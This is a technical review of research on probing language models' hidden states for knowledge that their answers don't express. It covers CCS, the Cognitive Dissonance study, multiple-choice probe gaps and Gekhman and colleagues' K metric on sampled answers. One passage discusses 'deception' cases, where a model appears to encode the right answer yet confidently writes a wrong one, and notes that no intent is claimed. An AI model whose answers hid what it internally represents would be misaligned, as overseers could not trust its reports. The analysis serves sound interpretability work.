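The post also tested probes with random weights and no training, which Burns and colleagues had not done. These probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. This is possible because of the rule that keeps the better of the two labellings. For a probe that guessed by tossing a coin, the rule would raise the expected score on 400 test questions only from 50% to about 52%. But if positive and negative reviews lie far apart in a model's hidden states, most random directions will separate them to some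 extent, and under the rule, this counts as success whichever group the probe labels positive. The chance level for CCS is therefore above 50%, even though there are only two options.

In a reply below the post, a member of the CCS team accepted the random baseline but disputed that the improvement was small, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. The comparison with the output depends on the rule but not on this baseline. The rule raises scores most where CCS is close to chance, so the scores for GPT-J and RoBERTa are probably more inflated than those for UnifiedQA.

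Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many "truth-like" directions and that it might be hard to pick out the one that represents the model's beliefs.

Judging by directions alone seems too pessimistic, because many directions can carry the same information. Suppose all true texts lie at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Every coordinate then separates them perfectly, and the coordinates are all at right angles to each other, but they all encode the same distinction. Roger's own results point this way, since removing the direction between the average true text and the average false text reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance.

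A more serious problem is that the loss does not measure whether answers are true. For any property that divides questions into two groups, a probe would have zero loss if it gave "Yes" a probability of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, with the opposite values for "No". Only the limits of a linear probe and the prominence of different features in the hidden states favour truth over such a property.

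*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on a 2023 paper of the same title, describes an experiment whose data included a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the CCS-type probes trained on this data learned the feature that corresponds to Alice's views instead of the one that corresponds to truth. A high CCS score on an ordinary dataset is still evidence that the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones, but the method is not guaranteed to find this separation elsewhere.

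CCS also assumes that one direction works for a claim and its negation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that whether this holds depends on the model. They trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success, the probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

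### Disagreements between output and probe

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-option design to questions closer to factual recall. It tested GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) on three datasets: BoolQ, SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false assertions written by crowdworkers). The output's choice was the more probable of two options, which were "true" and "false" for BoolQ and CREAK, and the correct answer and one wrong answer for SciQ. The probe was a logistic regression on the last hidden state of the final layer, trained on each dataset's labelled examples.

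| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The gaps range from 0.7 to 20.6 points, but two of the three datasets provide little evidence about hidden knowledge. On CREAK, output accuracy is at chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and think better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK. A constant preference for one of the two words could also explain the chance-level accuracy, because Liu and colleagues did not adjust the cut-off as Burns and colleagues did.

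About 62% of BoolQ answers are "yes", so if the test questions kept that balance, always answering "yes" would have scored within a point of every BoolQ result in the table. The small gap between probe and generated-answer accuracy on BoolQ may mean only that neither method extracted much information from these models.

SciQ is the only dataset where both methods are well above chance and the output is a choice between two actual answers instead of two fixed words. The gaps there are 2.7 and 4.5 points.

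To find out what lies behind the gaps, Liu and colleagues compared the probability that each method gives to the correct answer, question by question. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

| Name | Output's probability for the correct answer | Probe's probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Low | Near 50% |
| Heterogeneity | High on some questions, uncertain on others | High mostly where the output is uncertain, and uncertain where the output does well |
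| "Deception" | Low | High |

Liu and colleagues use "deception" for disagreements in which a model appears to encode the right answer clearly but confidently writes the wrong one. They take the word from earlier papers and don't claim that the models intend to deceive. They found such cases in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own. On BoolQ and SciQ, these cases were rare, and most disagreements involved uncertainty in the probe, the output, or both.

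They also report that on BoolQ and SciQ the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. That description is generous for GPT-J on SciQ, where the output was wrong on 15.9% of questions and the probe on 11.4%. Even if the two were never wrong on the same question, the probe would be right in about 1.4 times as many disagreements as the output, and any shared mistakes would increase that ratio.

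### Calibration and combining the two

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it assigns a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its output was reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly on the other two.

Better calibration doesn't always lead to better choices. If the output gives 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering the 90% to 60% fixes the calibration but leaves every choice unchanged. Accuracy improves only if the correction moves some answers across the 50% line, as the adjusted cut-off did in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Calibration explains less on SciQ, where the output was already fairly well calibrated. The finding there is better read as describing where the probe gains, which is on questions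 where at least one method is unsure.

In a talk on the paper, Casper (2023) attributes the difference in calibration to training, because the probe learns from many labelled examples and the output gets none. In support of this, GPT2-XL's output did better than the probe on SciQ and CREAK after the model was fine-tuned on correct question-answer pairs. Casper also mentions unpublished experiments in which probes trained with a contrast-consistency objective, as in CCS, gave similar results.

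Since the two methods make different mistakes, Liu and colleagues combined them with a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{ensemble}}(a \mid q) = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(a \mid q) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}(a \mid q)$$

Here $p_{\text{query}}$ is the output's probability, and they chose the weight λ using 500 validation examples from each dataset. Suppose λ, the probe's weight, is 0.7, and the probe assigns the correct answer 0.45 while the output assigns it 0.9. The weighted average is 0.585, which is above 0.5, so the combination is right although the probe alone is wrong.

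The combination beat the probe in four of six cases. On SciQ with GPT-J, it reached 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output. Its 1.9-point gain over the probe is less than half the probe's 4.5-point gain over the output, although Liu and colleagues call it nearly as large. The gain still shows that the output contains useful information that the probe misses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads the model's real beliefs and the output is a degraded version of them.

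They infer that some of this information must be encoded non-linearly. That doesn't follow, because the probe reads the hidden state after the answer, while the output's probabilities come from hidden states before each answer token. The two may be using different vectors.

### Newer models

The closest test on newer models uses three or four options instead of two. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared outputs and probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both from 2024. The prompt contains all the options, and the probe predicts the correct one from the hidden state just before the model would write its choice. These are the results on their knowledge benchmarks and on TruthfulQA:

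| Benchmark | Options | Qwen output | Probe's gain | Llama output | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Humanities | 4 | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 4 | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU STEM | 4 | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |

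On the five knowledge benchmarks, the probes beat the models' answers by an average of about half a point, though Park and colleagues write that the probes consistently outperform the answers. Even with labelled training data, the probes extracted almost no information that the output wasn't already using. So the small gaps in older models have, if anything, shrunk on ordinary knowledge questions. This result applies to probes of the hidden state just before the answer, and a probe that reads each option separately might do better.

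The gap of about 20 points on TruthfulQA is close to the 25 points estimated earlier for Mistral-7B. Here, however, the hidden state the probe reads can contain information about all the options, which makes the odd-one-out trick possible. These probes reached 80.1% and 76.3%, close to the 79.6% that TurnTrout's decision tree reached with the trick. Park and colleagues sampled four options per question, which may have weakened the trick, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap the trick explains.

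*LUMOS* covers larger models, the OLMo 2 family at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. On multiple-choice questions built from web text in that data, the models' accuracy rose with size from 70.1% to 74.3% and then 80.2%, while the probe's score fell from 83.3 to 82.5 and then 78.3. The probe was trained on one correct and one wrong answer per question. Its score is an average of its outputs, not a share of correct choices, so it can't be subtracted from the models' accuracy. Still, both trends fit the paper's conclusion that the gap narrows with scale.

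*LUMOS* also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. On questions from academic papers in the training data, the accuracy of these verdicts rose from 28.0% for the 7B model to 83.8% for the 32B model. Most of this rise could come from a change in the models' default verdict rather than better self-knowledge. The 7B model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so always replying "incorrect" would have scored about 24.5%. The 32B model answered 83.0% correctly, so always replying "correct" would have scored 83.0%. Comparing two answers to the same question would have cancelled out the effect of a default verdict.

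## Ranking a thousand sampled answers to entity questions

When an experiment offers only two options, the result depends heavily on which wrong answer the experimenter supplies. Every method looks good if that answer is implausible, but the model's output looks bad if it is a common misconception. Gekhman and colleagues instead took the wrong answers from the model. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how well a probe and three output-based scores ranked the correct answers above the wrong ones.

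### Building the pool of answers

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from Wikidata facts using fixed templates. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a book, "author" and the author's name. The question gives the subject and the relation, and the object is the gold answer.

Gekhman and colleagues assessed 24 relations on two criteria. The answer had to be hard to guess and have only one suitable level of detail. "Where was X born?" fails the second criterion because a city and a country could both be right. Five relations met both criteria, but the researchers dropped "Who is X's child?" because it overlaps with knowledge about spouses. This left spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

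They drew 500 questions for each relation, removed those with grading problems and set aside a tenth to choose the probe's layer. This left 1,683 to 1,770 test questions, depending on the model. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at temperature 1. This seems enough to find nearly every answer a model is at all likely to write. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 samples added new answers with a combined probability of only 0.003. If the gold answer was still missing, Gekhman and colleagues added it.

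Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model than the three in the main experiment and from a different family, judged the answers that didn't match the gold answer exactly. Its prompt gave a short series of steps, which for the spouse questions were to check that the proposed answer is a person, check whether it is the same person as the gold answer, then check again. To measure the judge's reliability, Gekhman and colleagues graded 1,080 answers by hand, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected.

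| Relation | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Recall of exact string matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Author | 94.0% | 100% | 35.0% |
| Manufacturer | 90.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 39.6% |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so about one in eleven accepted manufacturers was wrong. Recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

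The judge's perfect recall is uncertain because it rests on 540 rejected answers in the hand-graded sample, none of which was correct. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.55% among rejected answers. On the spouse questions alone, the judge rejected about 311,000 answers and accepted only about 3,600. At that error rate, it would have missed some 1,700 correct answers to these questions, and its recall would be about 66%. The real figure is probably much higher, because most rejected answers name an obviously different person. Gekhman and colleagues think the true recall is slightly below 100%.

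Grading errors of this kind probably don't create the gap. If they are unrelated to the scores, they pull every method's ranking towards chance, which makes a real difference harder to see. They matter more for K*, since a single wrong label can make a perfect ranking count as imperfect.

### What K measures

For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of correct candidate answers and *W* the set of wrong ones. If a scoring method *S* assigns a number to each candidate, K for this question is

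$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise. For one fact, the full definition averages this value over all ways of phrasing the question:

$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} K_q(S), \qquad K^*(S) = \mathbb{1}\left[K(S) = 1\right]$$

Here *Q* is the set of phrasings. Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing per question because sampling, grading and scoring so many answers already took a lot of computation. A K* of 1 therefore means the ranking was perfect for one wording of the question, and other wordings might have given a different ranking. K also doesn't test related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France.

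Several correct answers can be different names for the same thing, and K rewards a method for ranking all of them highly. Suppose there are two correct phrasings and three wrong answers. If one correct phrasing comes first and the other last, K is 3/6. If a wrong answer comes first, followed by the two correct phrasings, K is 4/6, even though the top answer is now wrong. (The paper uses this example but gives the values as 3/10 and 4/10, which must be a slip because there are only six pairs.)

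Every distinct answer also has the same weight in K, whether the model generated it once or 700 times. A scoring method can therefore raise its K a lot by ranking correct answers above rare wrong ones, and lose little by ranking the most frequent wrong answer too high.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, so the inserted gold answer was the only correct candidate. For these questions, K is the share of wrong answers that score below the gold answer.

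### Hidden knowledge and the three external scores

Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as a case in which some internal score *T* ranks answers better than every external score. Over *n* facts, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) \;>\; \max_{S \in E}\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S)\right\} + \Delta$$

where *E* is the set of all external scores and Δ is a margin that excludes chance differences. To set the margin, they divided the test questions for each relation into 50 random groups, calculated K for both scores in each group and required a paired t-test to be significant at the 5% level.

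The set *E* is unlimited because it includes the output probabilities under any prompt and any way of combining them. The study tests three scores: P(a|q), its length-normalised version (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and P(True).

They also tried asking the models to rate their confidence on scales such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 100, but dropped this after poor results in early experiments.

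Gekhman and colleagues say their results are a lower bound, because another internal score may do better than a linear probe. This is true of the internal K, but the best of three external scores is also a lower bound on the best possible external score, and a better prompt could raise it. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. The experiment shows that a probe beats three common external scores, which is weaker than the definition requires.

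### Training on questions the model can answer

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, for which the model's greedy answer matched the gold answer exactly. Each question had one correct and one wrong answer. To get the wrong answer, they sampled 200 more answers at temperature 2 and picked one of the wrong ones at random.

Both answers in a training pair belong to the same known question, so the probe can't separate them by learning to tell known questions from unknown ones. A probe trained on a mixture of the two could easily learn that distinction instead of correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that this risk is realistic in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They found that hidden states for correct answers largely overlapped with those for hallucinations that rest on strong associations from training,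 and that standard detection methods couldn't separate the two. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether the result is true.

The wrong answers in this experiment are also not obviously improbable, because the model itself generated them, at least at a high temperature. By contrast, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) notes that an earlier probing dataset by Azaria and Mitchell includes statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which language models would hardly ever generate.

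The design doesn't fully separate correctness from probability, though. The correct answer in every training pair is the greedy one, and the wrong answer is sampled at a temperature that favours unlikely tokens. The correct answer is therefore the more probable one in nearly all pairs, so a probe that measured only probability would fit the training data almost perfectly. However, the probe ranks answers to the test questions better than P(a|q) does, which suggests that it measures more than probability.

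Gekhman and colleagues also tried to keep the probe from learning facts about the test questions. No question appears in both the training and test sets, and for the spouse questions, no subject in one set is an answer in the other. The amount of training data doesn't seem to have limited the probe's performance, which was almost the same with 1,000 questions as with 2,000.

The probe's K rose through roughly the first third of the layers, then mostly stayed level, with a slight drop at the end. So the information the probe uses remains available almost until the model computes its output probabilities. The probe also did about as well with hidden states from the P(True) prompt as with those from the question and answer alone, which suggests that its advantage over P(True) doesn't depend on the difference in prompts.

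### The Volvo B58 question

One of the questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The gold answer is "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never produced in 1,000 samples. The judge also accepted "Volvo". (The filter that removes questions containing their own answer missed this one because it looks for the full gold answer.) These are Gemma's candidates and their scores:

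| Answer | Grade | Probability of writing it | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Correct | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Correct | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
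| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Under P(a|q), "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but lower than "BMW", so it scores higher in three of its four pairs. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all six answers and scores higher in none of its pairs, so K is 3/8.

Length normalisation makes the ranking slightly worse. Judging from the figures, it takes the square root of the probability of "Volvo" and the cube root of the probability of the longer "BMW Group". This raises them to 0.110 and 0.114, so "BMW Group" now scores higher. "Volvo" wins only two pairs, "Volvo Buses" still wins none, and K falls to 2/8.

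P(True) gives a very different ranking. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, which counts as a failure. "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly. Gemma gives a high rating to a correct answer that it practically never writes, but it rates three other answers, two of them wrong, almost as highly.

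The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1. It also ranks "BMW", the answer Gemma writes most often, second to last, which a probe that measured only probability wouldn't do.

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its highest score is only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six, including the two correct ones. Four of the six labels would still be right, because four answers are wrong. With the same cut-off, P(True) would accept "Volvo Buses", "Volvo", "BMW" and "BMW Group" and reject the other two. It would also get four labels right, although it ranks three of the eight pairs incorrectly.

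With only one pair of answers, the gap between methods would depend on the pair. All four would choose correctly between "Volvo" and "BMW engines", but only the probe would choose correctly between "Volvo" and "BMW".

Adding the gold answer makes a big difference here too. Without "Volvo Buses", there would be four pairs, and K would be 3/4 for P(a|q), 2/4 for each of the other two external scores and 4/4 for the probe. P(a|q) would be the best external score, and the probe's relative lead over the best external score would be 33% instead of 60%. P(a|q) is unlikely to rank an inserted answer highly, since answers are inserted only when the model didn't write them. P(True) doesn't have this problem, so it is the more meaningful external score when the pool contains inserted answers.

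### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K and a higher K* than every external score in all 12 combinations of three models and four relations, and all the differences were statistically significant. The 12 results aren't independent, since the models answered largely the same questions and each model had one probe for all four relations, but they are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

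P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the average relative gap of 40% is the probe's lead over P(True). Gekhman and colleagues chart the absolute values of K without listing them, but the relative gaps limit their possible range. K can't exceed 1, so if the probe's K is 1.57 times the external K, the external K is at most 0.64. If the external score does at least as well as chance, its K is at least 0.5, and the absolute gap is between 0.29 and 0.36.

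| Model | Samples per question | Relative gap in K | Highest possible external K | Estimated absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 48% | 0.68 | 0.24–0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 57% | 0.64 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 200 | 12.5% | 0.89 | 0.06–0.11 |

The last two columns are rough because they treat the average of four relative gaps as if it came from a single measurement. The ceiling must hold for at least one relation, since the average couldn't otherwise be so large, but it might not hold for every relation.

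For Gemma and Mistral, these limits mean P(True) can't have been a good ranking method for at least one relation. An external K of 0.64 would put the wrong answer first in more than a third of the pairs, compared with half for random scores. A large relative gap therefore doesn't require an exceptionally good probe. For example, a K of 0.79 for the probe and 0.50 for P(True) would give Gemma's 57%, while a K of 0.80 for the probe and 0.70 for P(True) would give Llama's 14%. The two probes here are almost equally good, so nearly all of the difference between the models comes from P(True).

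Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama's gap is small because its P(True) is comparatively good. The probe's lead over the other two external scores is considerably larger than 14%. So Llama shows less hidden knowledge than Gemma partly because it is better at judging proposed answers when asked. The result doesn't mean that Llama writes nearly everything it encodes.

### Why the models differ

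Under greedy decoding, the three models answered similar shares of the questions correctly (Llama 22.1%, Mistral 18.8%, Gemma 22.7%), so their gaps in K don't come from a difference in overall knowledge of these facts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest the gaps come from differences in training data, training methods or architecture, but their experiment can't separate these.

The prompts also differed. The one for Llama and Mistral told them to try their best but let them output "None" if they couldn't answer, an option Gemma's prompt didn't include. Gekhman and colleagues wrote a shorter prompt for Gemma because it doesn't support a separate system prompt, and joining the two parts of the original prompt hadn't worked well enough.

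When Llama or Mistral is uncertain, some of its 1,000 samples may be "None", leaving fewer for names. Gemma has to give a name even when it is uncertain, so its pool may contain more wrong names. In line with this explanation, a random sample from Gemma was right less often than one from Llama (11.3% compared with 16.4%), but Gemma produced at least one correct answer on more questions. Gemma's answers could also vary more for other reasons.

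It is harder to see why the "None" option would change K very much, since it is a single wrong answer in the pool, often among hundreds. If it takes probability from all the names in equal proportion, their order under P(a|q) stays the same. The option could still affect K by changing which wrong names are in the pool, but the direction of this effect is unclear because more guessing could add either difficult or easy ones.

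The prompt for P(True) might matter more, because P(True) determines the gap. For this prompt, Gekhman and colleagues joined the system and user parts for Gemma, a format that had worked badly when they asked it questions. If the joined prompt also made Gemma's verdicts worse, part of the 57% comes from the prompt. This can't be the main explanation for the differences between models, because Mistral had the same prompts as Llama and its gap was more than three times as large.

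Ties could also contribute. In the Volvo example, Gemma gives four answers a P(True) above 0.92, and two of them have the same score to three decimal places. A model whose scores cluster near 1 will lose some pairs to ties, even if it scores the correct answer slightly higher before rounding. It is unclear how often this happened.

Gekhman and colleagues also suggest two ways that post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, might cause hidden knowledge in general. It may concentrate probability on a single answer, making correct alternatives very unlikely, or it may reward fluent style over factual accuracy. Either effect could explain why a model assigns a low P(a|q) to a correct answer. They explain less about the 40% figure, which measures the probe's lead over P(True), because P(True) doesn't require the model to write the answer. Comparing a model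 before and after post-training would test these explanations more directly.

A large gap in K also doesn't guarantee a large practical benefit. Gemma has the largest gap, but its accuracy improved the least when the probe chose the final answer.

### Larger models and related measurements

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, using 200 samples per question instead of 1,000 to save computation. The probe again had the highest K and K* for all four relations, with an average lead in K of 12.5%. So the gap isn't limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

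Qwen3's smaller percentage doesn't show that gaps shrink with model size, because Llama has almost the same percentage (14%) with a quarter as many parameters. Qwen3 also comes from a different family, and its smaller pool contains fewer rare answers. Testing several sizes within one family would separate the effect of size from these differences.

*LUMOS* does this with the OLMo 2 models but doesn't measure K. For rare facts, it reports an internal separability of 84% and a behavioural accuracy of 54%. The 84% is again an average probe score, so the 30-point difference is not a gap in K. A probe could give correct answers an average score of 0.84 and still rank them poorly if it gave many wrong answers 0.9.

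The same study includes questions about events after the models' release. Without example questions in the prompt, the 7B model's average probe score was 80 to 83% on facts from its training data and 61 to 64% on the later events. The 32B model's scores were 71 to 78% and about 51%. Such drops would be expected if the probes depend on information from training. That explanation fits less well with the 32B model's score on one of the two sets of later events, which rose to 70% with five examples in the prompt. The questions about later events aren't a representative sample, because *LUMOS* removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly in open-ended form.

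Another experiment shows that hidden states can contain both the right answer and the model's wrong answer. Besides the probe for the correct option described earlier, Park and colleagues trained a second one to predict which option the model would choose. Its accuracy was often above 90%, and it was more accurate than the probe for the correct option. This fits the Volvo example, in which Gemma's output strongly favours "BMW" while a probe on its hidden states favours "Volvo Buses". A probe's ranking therefore depends on whether its training labels mark the correct answer or the model's choice.

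A probe that ranks answers well may not use information specific to the model that wrote them. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that, on factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5% better than another model's did. The same test could be applied to K by using Llama's hidden states to rank Gemma's candidates. If they ranked the candidates as well as Gemma's own hidden states, the gap would be much weaker evidence that Gemma in particular encodes facts it doesn't express.

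## Correct answers ranked first that the model almost never writes

The gold answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the pools also allow a separate test. If a gold answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the model practically never writes it in reply to that question. If a probe still ranks this answer above every wrong candidate, that suggests the hidden states contain a fact that the model doesn't express when it answers normally.

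### Four percentages

Gekhman and colleagues report four figures for this test, averaged over their three models:

| Condition | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The samples don't include the gold answer itself | 64% |
| The samples don't include any correct answer | 56% |
| The model never writes the gold answer, but the probe ranks it above every wrong candidate | 9% |
| The samples include no correct answer, the gold answer's P(a\|q) is below 0.01, and the probe's K* is 1 | 7.2% |

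The first two figures differ because, on about 8% of the questions, the model never wrote the gold answer as the dataset records it but did write another form that the judge accepted, such as "Volvo" for "Volvo Buses".

The difference between 9% and 7.2% probably has the same cause. The probability condition can hardly explain it, because a model that writes an answer with probability 0.01 would miss it in all 1,000 samples with a probability of only $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. Nearly every gold answer that is missing from the samples should therefore meet this condition anyway. But the 7.2% also excludes questions where the model wrote the right answer under another name, and the 9% seems to include them. (The paper's wording leaves this slightly open.)

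On this reading, the probe ranked the gold answer first on 14% of the questions where that exact answer was missing from the samples (9 out of 64), and on 13% of those with no correct sample (7.2 out of 56). So the probe also failed to identify the answer on about seven in eight of the questions that a model never answered correctly.

Inserting the missing gold answers increased the share of questions on which the probe's top answer was correct. The increase was 11.9 percentage points for Mistral and 9.1 for Llama, but only 3.9 for Gemma, the model with the largest gap in K.

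### What a thousand wrong samples imply

Let *p* be the total probability of all correct ways of answering a question. The probability that 1,000 independent samples contain none of them is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so a question with no correct samples has a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on *p*. The bound applies to one question at a time. Among 1,000 questions with *p* at 0.003, about 50 would have no correct sample, so a few of the questions in the 56% may have a *p* slightly above the bound.

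Many inserted answers are probably far below that level. The length-normalised probability of "Volvo Buses" was about 0.001, and if that is an average over three tokens, the probability of the whole answer is around one in a billion. Not every missed answer is this unlikely, since *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers often appear among high-probability candidates that the model doesn't select.

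### Why inserting answers never raises K* for P(a|q)

Inserting the gold answer did not raise K* for P(a|q) in any of the 12 combinations of model and relation, and it lowered K* in seven. The way the test works almost guarantees this.

Suppose all 1,000 samples are wrong and contain 230 different answers. The most frequent answer must have appeared at least five times, so its probability is probably around 0.5% or higher (for the Volvo question, it was 76%). The gold answer would need to be more probable than this answer to rank first under P(a|q), but 1,000 samples would miss an answer with a probability of 0.5% less than 1% of the time.

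Inserting the gold answer can lower K* when the model already wrote a correct answer under another name and P(a|q) ranked that name first. The gold answer is then a second correct candidate, and if any wrong answer outranks it, K* drops from 1 to 0.

The average K for P(a|q) rose after Gekhman and colleagues inserted correct answers into the pools. In 97% of the cases where K rose, the model had produced no correct answer, so they had set K to 0 before the insertion. The pools contain many strings that the model wrote once by chance and that have tiny probabilities. An inserted answer raises K above 0 if it outranks even one of them.

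The comparison with P(a|q) is therefore weak evidence on whether hidden states contain more information than the output can reveal. P(True) would be a better comparison, but Gekhman and colleagues discuss the effect of the insertion only for P(a|q) and the probe, so it is unclear how many of these answers P(True) would also have ranked first.

Probes sometimes add little to this kind of score. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compared a probe with the difference between the model's YES and NO scores on a verification task. The probe ranked items better by 0.076 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one. That task doesn't test factual recall, so the margin could be larger on factual questions.

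### How often would a random score rank the gold answer first?

A random score puts the one correct answer above *n* wrong ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. The spouse questions average an estimated 220 to 245 wrong answers each, which gives a rate of 0.4 to 0.5%. The probe's 13 to 14% is around 30 times that rate.

Using the average pool size can understate the random rate, because small pools contribute much more to that rate than large ones. If half the questions had 10 wrong candidates and the other half had 450, the average would still be 230, but a random score would rank the gold answer first 4.7% of the time. The estimate also comes only from spouse questions. Pools for manufacturer questions are probably smaller, because there are fewer manufacturers than people.

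Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the result. A random score would reach 13% only if a typical pool held six or seven wrong answers. Pools should tend to be large for questions that a model never answers correctly, because the model is mostly guessing.

### Form and familiarity

A random score is too weak a baseline, though, because the inserted gold answer comes from a database, while the model wrote the competing answers. A probe that could detect this difference would rank the gold answer highly without any information about the fact.

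The probe could have learned to score answers higher when they look like database entries. Every correct answer in its training data matched the database string exactly, while high-temperature sampling can give the wrong answers an odd form.

Differences in form can strongly affect how well a probe chooses between sampled answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on logic problems, using models that run the same layers several times. For 39 questions, the four sampled answers included both correct and wrong ones. The probe chose a correct answer on 34 of these questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the text contained a final-answer line, succeeded on 35. Most of the sets of four included an answer too malformed to parse, and avoiding it was often enough to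 choose a correct one.

Factual questions leave less room for this shortcut because the pools are full of ordinary names, and the gold answer has to outrank all of them. A probe that rejected every malformed string but chose at random among the rest would reach 13% only if six or seven well-formed wrong answers remained. Gekhman and colleagues report that a length limit, which removes answers with added explanations, didn't affect their findings. A subtler cue could still help a probe, such as the database using "Columbia Records" where a model might write "Columbia".

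A probe might also rank the gold answer first because it responds to known people. Every gold answer has a Wikidata entry, whereas some of the model's guesses about a spouse may be invented names. But such a probe would also favour famous wrong answers, which are common. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that correct options in multiple-choice datasets are often less popular than the wrong ones, measured by Wikipedia page views. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between page views and the probability a model gives to a name averaged 0.70. A preference for familiar names would therefore often work against the correct answer, at least on those datasets.

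### The missing control

A simple control would show how much form and familiarity contribute. For each question, an experimenter could insert the gold answer to another question about the same relation, such as somebody else's spouse, and count how often the probe ranks it first. A rate near the random baseline would rule out both explanations. If the rate were near 13%, the original result would provide almost no evidence about hidden facts.

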